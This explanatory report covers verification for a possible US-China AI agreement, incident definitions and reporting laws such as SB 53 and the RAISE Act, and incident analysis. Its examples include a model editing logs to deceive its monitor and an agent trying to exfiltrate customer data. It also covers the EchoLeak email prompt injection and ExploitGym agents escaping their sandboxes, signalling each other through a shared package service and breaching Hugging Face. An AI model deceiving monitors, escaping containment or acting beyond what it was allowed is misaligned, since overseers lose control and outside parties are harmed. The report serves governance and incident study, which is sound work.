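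The estimated costs are low. Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, and taps inside it about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be less than $1 million at the boundary and about $20 million to $150 million inside. The prover would also have to store its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips could send out at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That figure leaves out the servers and electricity needed to run the drives, but more efficient formats could reduce it greatly.

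The system's designers produced all of these estimates, and Cankaya wrote or co-wrote each one. The estimates leave out what may be the largest expenses, such as guards, inspections, shielding for the building and attempts by independent experts to break in. A small demonstration with one AI server, one tap and one checking computer could test much of the technology. Testing whether the system could withstand a state that had years to practise on its own copy would be much harder and would require at least a long series of serious attacks on a working version.

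## Could verification support an agreement between the United States and China?

Even verification technology that withstood every attack would be of no use unless the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, wanted an agreement and let each other check compliance. By late November 2026, they had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is keeping its commitments.

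### Why rivals may refuse a deal that both prefer

Suppose two states, A and B, can each either limit their most advanced AI work or race ahead in secret. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B keeps to the limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B both prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 3, to a race, which gives each 1. But if neither can detect cheating, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps to the limits, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, because China might continue during an American pause.

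Now suppose that inspections have a probability p of exposing a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too. The cheat then gets 1 instead of 5, so the average score from cheating is:

5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

This is less than 3 if p is greater than 0.5. Inspections can therefore miss many violations and still make honesty the better choice.

The speed of a secret project matters because inspectors may discover it too late to change anything. Suppose they have a 10% chance each month of finding the project, and it gives its owner a lasting lead if it finishes undetected. If the project takes 18 months, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, and cheating is worth only 1.6 on average. If it takes six months, the chance is about 47% and cheating is worth 3.1, slightly more than honesty. Faster AI research could therefore undermine an agreement even if inspections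 stayed as good.

Inspections can also expose secrets. If those secrets are worth 1 point to each state, mutual restraint is worth 2 points, which still beats a race, but if they are worth 2 points, neither state gains anything by signing. More thorough inspections tend to catch more cheating but also expose more secrets, so states might pay for methods that confirm compliance without revealing models or data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a human inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. It thinks credible checks on low-sensitivity work are possible today on a limited scale, using secure features of recent Nvidia chips. For extremely sensitive work, it expects that states would first need to invest heavily in data-centre security.

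The real scores are unknown, and the two governments may not agree on them. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). If a secret lead were worth 11 instead of 5, inspectors would need a better than 80% chance of finding a violation in time. A state that was confident of winning might score an open race at 4. It would then prefer racing to mutual restraint, and no inspection could change that preference.

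Chinese policymakers may see the stakes differently. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If so, China has less to gain from cheating on an agreement to stop a race toward it, but also less reason to admit inspectors for the sake of such an agreement.

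Detection deters only if the other state responds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, stops at detection and leaves the response open. If B caught A and did nothing, A would keep its 5 points however good the inspections were.

### Turning goals into claims that someone can check

Researchers from both countries have begun working together on what checks might be acceptable. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification can give each country more confidence that others are upholding shared safety commitments. This could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. The paper's twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann.

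The paper draws lessons from past cooperation about what the two countries could and could not achieve, then examines how to turn a governance goal into a concrete claim. A goal such as "slow the automation of AI research" is too vague to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of narrower claims: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Each covers only part of the goal. For example, a state could truthfully claim that the chips at every declared site do only inference, while training a model at an undeclared site.

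Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight would include inspections, proof would include cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure would include monitoring devices in a data centre. Shih and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary. For the claim about inference, for example, inspectors would still need to look for undeclared chips, because a proof would cover only the declared work.

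Shih and colleagues want to support dialogue now, to prepare for more capable systems that may need more ambitious measures. Their paper is far from a draft treaty. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust.

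Nuclear arms control is a warning against waiting too long to work on verification. According to War on the Rocks, negotiators failed to agree a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks. Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, as a more encouraging precedent. Joint technical work can evidently make intrusive checks acceptable, but this experiment took place 25 years after the treaty, when relations between the two governments had already improved. An AI agreement modelled on the 1963 treaty might limit large training runs in known data centres and leave out whatever was harder to detect.

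### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, according to *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They did reach an agreement in November 2024 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no parallel statement.

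The US government was more forthcoming after the September summit, which it hosted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The leaders' own remarks had less in common. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

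The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, cites Reuters' reporting that the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

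Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but when NBC asked what minimal guardrails would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

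The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Xi's sentence is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

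An inspector would have little basis for judging compliance. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. For example, an officer who approved a hundred machine-selected targets in one minute would be "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

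### How much should the two countries attempt?

In one of the most ambitious proposals, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available. The coalition would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. Verification would be a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

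"Pacing the Frontier", a request of 28 July 2026 by leading figures from all the major AI developers, asked the US government to support work on tools that would help people deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development, according to Amodo. A government could fund such tools without deciding whether to slow development. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, goes further and argues that research on controlling AI needs time above all, and that the United States and China could help create that time.

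Amodo wants verification tools ready before governments need them, so that neither the United States nor China has to trust the other naively. The idea also has support in China. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University titled an August article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound because tools that take years to develop will not be available in a crisis unless someone starts early. Amodo also reports that the startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods against a government-funded team of attackers that publishes its results, including failures. A sceptical government would learn more from independent attacks like these than from a demonstration by the designers.

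Talks could succeed before verification tools exist. Governments can exchange warnings without them, and talks could help engineers decide which claims the tools should check. Binding limits on frontier training depend more on verification, because a state that complied could lose a great deal if its rival cheated.

Sceptics doubt that better tools would bring such limits much closer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both a reason to keep going. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative US think tank, wanted the summit judged by whether it strengthened American leverage and avoided strategic concessions. Bessent says the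 United States "must stay ahead", and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". On these views, an agreement that reliably restrained both countries might be worse for Washington than no agreement.

Some of these disagreements are about facts that tests could establish, while others are about what governments want.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
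| How small a hidden data centre can a verifier find? | Technical | Exercises in which one team tries to hide a site |
| Can checks protect weights and customers' data? | Technical | Independent attacks on working prototypes |
| Would Washington give up part of its lead? | Political | A decision by its leaders |
| Would either state admit the other's inspectors? | Political, though better privacy would help | Negotiation, perhaps after joint trials |
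| What happens after a violation? | Political | A response agreed in advance |

Even the technical answers are uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a verifier could detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it bases this on one analysis and acknowledges that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block an agreement before technical ones do.

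Political decisions can also create technical problems for verification. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own. Researchers have so far demonstrated exact recomputation only on Nvidia chips. The more China relies on its own chips, the more a verifier would need Chinese chipmakers to reveal how those chips work.

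### Starting with warnings and shared tests

Many specialists favour steps that require no inspections. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. It would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. It also recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, a lesson drawn from the stalled 2024 talks in Geneva.

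The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, sees particular value in sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. Officials could handle the more sensitive exchanges, and experts could cover the rest in unofficial meetings. This sharing could change how each country sees the stakes, though it would not place limits on either. If both governments concluded from the tests that the winner of a race might lose control of its own system, they would see 5 points as too high a score for a secret lead. If that score fell below 3, neither state would gain by cheating on a partner that kept to the limits.

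To use an incident channel, the United States and China would also have to agree on what should trigger a warning. Specialists interviewed by VOA gave different examples. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more warnings, some of which would reveal embarrassing failures at a country's leading companies. Limiting warnings to serious harm would protect more secrets, but neither country would be warned about break-ins that did little damage and could have shown it what to guard against.

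Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. That would be difficult if officials first had to establish whether the incident was an accident or an attack. Triolo adds that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that whether it survived periods of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

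Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might learn of an incident from the other country or the news before its own company reported it.

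## What counts as an AI incident, and how is one detected and reported?

California and the European Union already require some AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. Triolo thinks the United States and China would both need domestic rules of this kind. The existing laws define an incident differently, so a company might have to report an event in California but not in the EU, or the reverse. Definitions also affect what companies look for, because a company that has to report only injuries has little legal reason to check whether a model tampers with its own logs.

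### Five definitions

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident, which differ most on whether an event must cause harm to count.

The 2024 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it results in harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

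The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, counts "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system as an incident. This includes unproven events and events that hurt nobody.

The EU AI Act's definition is narrower than the OECD's because it covers only a "serious incident". An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

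California's SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the copy in a database of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of the following is a "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
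- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not apply in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

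New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Three invented events

Suppose software that controls traffic signals gives two intersecting roads a green light at the same time, and a car seriously injures a cyclist. In a second case, the hypothetical coding agent tries to send customer records to an outside server, but a filter blocks the transfer before any data leaves. In a third, a frontier model that its developer uses internally edits a log to hide a command from the monitor, though the command itself does no damage.

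| Definition | Injured cyclist | Breach stopped in time | Deceived monitor, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | Unclear; depends on whether harm was near |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The EU and the two states therefore cover almost opposite cases. The state laws do not cover the cyclist's injury because ordinary signal software is not a frontier model. They would cover it if a frontier model had been running the signals and had escaped its operator's control. None of the three laws covers the blocked transfer, so a company could have hundreds of similar incidents without having to tell a regulator.

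The developer would have to decide whether the edited log demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the state laws leave open to interpretation. The exception for tests seems narrow. It probably would not apply if a model unexpectedly hid its actions during a test of its hacking skills, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. A more basic problem is that the developer can report only the deception it notices, and it is less likely to notice deception as models become harder to monitor.

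The laws also leave it unclear where one incident ends and another begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Suppose the same flaw leads unsupervised agents at 60 companies to steal $20 million each. If the thefts count as one incident, the $1.2 billion loss is above the threshold for catastrophic risk, but if they count as 60 incidents, each loss is far below it.

According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 also disagreed on whether deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with a faked video, should count as an incident. They were also divided over gradual effects on society, such as job losses from automation, which have no single identifiable cause. Reporting laws are poorly suited to gradual effects because reporting deadlines run from a specific event.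 Governments can instead track job losses through employment statistics.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers are roughly the companies that put these systems on the market. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. When EU lawmakers reached their provisional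 deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the rules the deal would delay.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers report incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025) explicitly excludes this reporting duty. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus did not delay the duty.

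| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
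| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws also require developers to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

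So in December 2026, the maker of the traffic software does not yet have to report the cyclist's injury under the AI Act, though other laws may apply. If a general-purpose model with systemic risk had caused the same injury, its provider would have to inform the AI Office. When Article 73 takes effect, some reports on high-risk systems will also go to the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus put the office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines.

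California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline can fall more than 12 days apart, because the two states count from different points. Suppose engineers find strong signs on 1 March that a model has edited its logs, and confirm it on 20 March. If those signs justify a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the deadline 4 April. New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, allows a developer to amend its report later, so it can report on time before it has a full explanation.

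New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must also report. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law.

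Under both states' deadlines, a developer that takes six months to notice an incident is still on time if it reports promptly afterwards.

### How companies find out

Companies detect incidents in several layers, and the faster layers have less context. According to Sidhu and colleagues, filters and classifiers first screen prompts and outputs while the system is in use. They can block a harmful answer before anyone reads it, but they have to work almost immediately and often from little text.

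More powerful classifiers then review the flagged interactions more slowly. They can consider a whole session, which may reveal that a harmless-looking command is one step of an attack. Interactions the first layer didn't flag never reach them, unless the company sends all its traffic for slower review. OpenAI comes close to doing this with its internal coding agents, whose monitoring it described in March 2026. Help Net Security reports that this review covers 99.9% of traffic, a measure of how much the monitor reads, not how much misbehaviour it catches.

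Periodic reviews of combined logs are another way to detect incidents. If someone spreads an attack over twenty accounts, each session may look harmless, and a reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing sessions. The review may happen weeks after the attack has ended.

People are the last layer of detection. Users complain, employees raise concerns, researchers publish findings and journalists investigate. A 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents, a term engineers generally use for failures such as outages and slow responses. Software can usually detect an outage more easily than, say, unfair treatment of job applicants, so people may well find a larger share of the incidents that regulators care about. The figure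 also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so monitors may catch less than 61.7% of all incidents.

Even a company with excellent monitoring has only some of the information about an incident. A model's developer knows how it works but may never see what happens in a customer's product, and the customer sees the effects without having access to the model's workings. The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses often prevent them from seeing each other's data. It also reports that incidents mostly become known through journalism, social media and lawsuits, often too late to prevent further harm.

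Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly covered ways to trace problems in downstream products that other companies build. Companies may do more than they publish, but customers and regulators cannot rely on practices they do not know about.

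Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for their average time to detect an incident, with consequences such as an outside audit if they miss the targets. This would partly make up for reporting deadlines that start only when an incident is discovered, but the average would still leave out incidents that nobody ever finds.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

A near miss can reveal the same weakness as an accident before anyone gets hurt. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University therefore want companies to report near misses and incidents of every severity. Minor events can also add up to a serious problem that no single report would reveal.

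The main objection is that an agency that received every case would struggle to find the important ones among so many. OpenAI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra produced about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a developer whose agents completed a million tasks a day would have more than 600 cases to assess daily.

The *LessWrong* post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* reads the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its testing environment, even if it does no harm. Such a broad rule could make reports routine because, as the post points out, it is essentially impossible to make a networked environment truly secure.

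One response, which drew support at the London meeting, is to make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. But voluntary systems tend to miss many incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), a review of two public incident databases, identifies the lack of legal duties or rewards as a likely reason for under-reporting. Companies have even less reason to report a near miss than an accident, because outsiders are unlikely to hear of a near miss.

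A better compromise would be to require full reports only for the most informative near misses, such as cases in which only the last safeguard stopped the model. Companies could report the rest as monthly totals by type. SB 53 already follows the first half of this approach by requiring reports of some harmless deception. The totals would be useful only alongside information about the monitor, since a company could reduce them by monitoring less carefully.

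### Confidential or public reports?

California and New York both keep incident reports confidential and exempt from public records requests, though officials may share them with other parts of government. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with California's legislators and governor may have redactions to protect what companies call trade secrets. Members of the public can file reports through a California website, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

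Keeping incident reports confidential has advantages. A detailed public report might explain how to repeat an attack before other companies have fixed the same flaw. Companies may also be more candid if their reports will not immediately attract press coverage or be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

When incident reports are confidential, other developers may not learn from the incident, and the public cannot judge whether the agency did anything about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. According to The Future Society, regulators often lack the expertise to interpret what companies disclose or the authority to act on it, so a confidential report could go unused.

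California and New York plan to publish annual summaries of anonymized, combined information instead, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Summaries work well when many companies file many reports, but only a few companies train frontier models. If California received three reports in a year, any detail in the summary could identify the companies, but readers would learn very little without it.

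Delayed publication would be more useful. The agency could keep a report confidential while companies fix the flaw, then publish what happened and which safeguard failed, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker. The company's name matters less to other developers than the technical lesson, although customers have good reason to want the name.

### How much should companies log?

Investigators need to know what the user asked, what the system did, which version was running and what permissions it had. For an agent, the important step may be one of thousands. A company that records more is more likely to have captured that step, but it also stores more about its users' health, finances or work.

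Removing names from data does not fully protect sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered such information from anonymised data. They recommend that companies collect only the data they need to detect and document incidents, restrict access to it, and store it so that any unauthorised change is detectable. They acknowledge that collecting less can leave an investigator with too little detail.

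Deleting full logs after a short period, except for flagged sessions, would reduce the privacy risk. But if a company deletes the log of an unflagged session after 30 days and the user discovers the harm after 60, investigators will not have the log. Keeping a hash of the log would let them verify a copy that the user had saved, but they could not recover the log from the hash.

The right balance between evidence and privacy depends on what a system can do. An agent that can make payments justifies keeping more detailed records, and keeping them for longer, than a program that suggests recipes. A company could also keep commands, permissions and version numbers for longer than the text of conversations, which usually contains more personal information. This would preserve much of the evidence of what an agent did but less of why it did it, because its reasoning and instructions are in the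 text.

### What a report should contain

There is no common template for incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues compare proposals from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, and find differences that would make it hard to combine the results:

- **Dates.** The Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining it. For the traffic lights, this could be when the signals returned to normal or when the company repaired the software.
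- **Systems.** The Commission concentrates on identifying the product, CSET wants detailed technical documents, and the OECD is more interested in how people were using the system.
- **Causes.** The Commission asks for a likely cause at first and a definite one in the final report. The OECD and CSET ask for more detailed categories from the start.
- **People affected.** The Commission focuses on users, while the OECD includes other groups. The injured cyclist was not a user of the traffic software, so a form limited to users could leave her out.

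Existing incident databases also differ in what they record. Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with a similar collection called AIAAIC, using data from 2024, and found only six data fields in common. Sidhu and colleagues don't think everyone needs to classify incidents the same way, because one scheme may describe causes and another the harm. Conflicting legal definitions are a bigger problem, since they determine what a company has to report.

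Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, all linked by one number. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describes what the system did separately from what might have caused it. This suits short deadlines, because a company can report within 72 hours even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

The template is less suitable for near misses. It requires the reporter to name the affected parties and choose a type of harm, but has no option for an event that harmed nobody. Its list of intended uses includes hiring and facial recognition but not software development, so a coding agent would be classified as "other". Both problems would be easy to fix, and Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point.

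California and New York require much less. Their reporting forms must ask for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could answer all four without identifying the model version or confirming that it kept the logs.

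## How is an AI incident reconstructed, and what did the investigations of 2026 find?

An incident report that gives only a date and a short description shows that something went wrong, but not why. To explain it, investigators need records of what the system received and did, and a method for analyzing them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes one adapted from the study of human error in industries such as aviation. If a pilot pulls the wrong lever, a good crash investigator also asks why the levers looked alike and why the airline's training had not prepared the pilot for that. The proposed method similarly treats an agent's mistake as the last in a series of causes.

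### Three kinds of cause

System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that prepares the model's input and carries out its commands. Contextual factors, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with false information, are specific to one occasion.

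Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its input. It may overlook part of the input (observation), misinterpret it (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a good choice wrongly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

| Kind of cause | Most useful records |
|---|---|
| System factors | System documents, logs of recent changes, inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffolding |
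| Contextual factors | The user's request, outside content the agent read, and each tool's version, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | The model's reasoning text, replies and actions |

Some causes fit more than one category. For example, a badly specified reward is part of the system, but it also describes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category makes it easier to see what to fix.

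### The wrong Dr Rao

Suppose a clinic employs two doctors, Anita Rao and Vikram Rao. A receptionist tells an AI agent to move Dr Rao's Friday appointments to Monday, meaning Anita's. The agent moves Vikram's instead and reports that it has moved Dr Rao's appointments. As a result, 14 patients arrive on the wrong day.

The ambiguous request is a contextual factor. Investigators would look for system factors by comparing the data the calendar sent with the data the scaffolding passed to the model. If the calendar listed both doctors and the scaffolding passed on only the first, the model could not have noticed the ambiguity. The system prompt might also include an instruction to finish tasks without asking questions.

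If both names did reach the model, its reasoning text could help to distinguish between four cognitive errors that would all lead to the same final message from the agent. Reasoning that never mentions Anita suggests a failure of observation. If the model mentions both doctors but wrongly concludes that Anita doesn't work on Fridays, it has misunderstood the calendar. If it recognises the ambiguity and guesses, the failure is in decision-making. If it settles on Anita and then enters Vikram's staff number, the failure is in execution.

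Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to identify the exact model and system version and to include redacted logs. Developers would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. But some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. If the clinic had such an agreement, investigators might have only the altered calendar and the receptionist's memory.

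Outsiders usually have even less information. Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's private information by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without the logs and the details of Microsoft's fix, they also could not judge how much risk remained.

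### Replaying the run

Logs suggest explanations, and investigators can test some of them by running the agent again with one thing changed. They need the same model version, settings, scaffolding and tools, and a copy of the surroundings as they were at the time. Suppose they run the clinic's agent 100 times under each of five conditions, using a copy of a calendar that lists the two doctors in random order. The invented results are:

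| Conditions | Wrong doctor, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As in the incident: one name reaches the model, no questions allowed | 50 |
| The receptionist writes "Anita Rao" | 0 |
| Both names reach the model | 48 |
| The agent may ask questions | 51 |
| Both names reach the model and the agent may ask questions | 3 |

Passing on both names hardly helps an agent that isn't allowed to ask questions, because it still has to guess. Allowing questions doesn't help either if the agent sees only one name, because it then has no reason to ask. An investigator who changed only one of these factors at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

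Real systems can have the same problem. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the flattery, although each had looked beneficial alone.

Replay can show which changes would have made the error less likely, but people still have to decide who was at fault. The clinic's receptionist could have prevented the mistake by typing a first name, but the developer could have expected people to use surnames.

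Replays also show what tends to happen under certain conditions, which is slightly different from what happened in the incident. Rare errors are especially hard to study. If an agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 runs, 100 replays have about a 90% chance of showing no mistakes. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test. Replay doesn't change the model's training, so an investigator who suspects that training caused the behaviour would have to train another version without the suspected part and compare the two. For a frontier model, only the developer could afford that training.

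### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, which are closed test environments, and were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and on 8 July some of them began using it as a message board.

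Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

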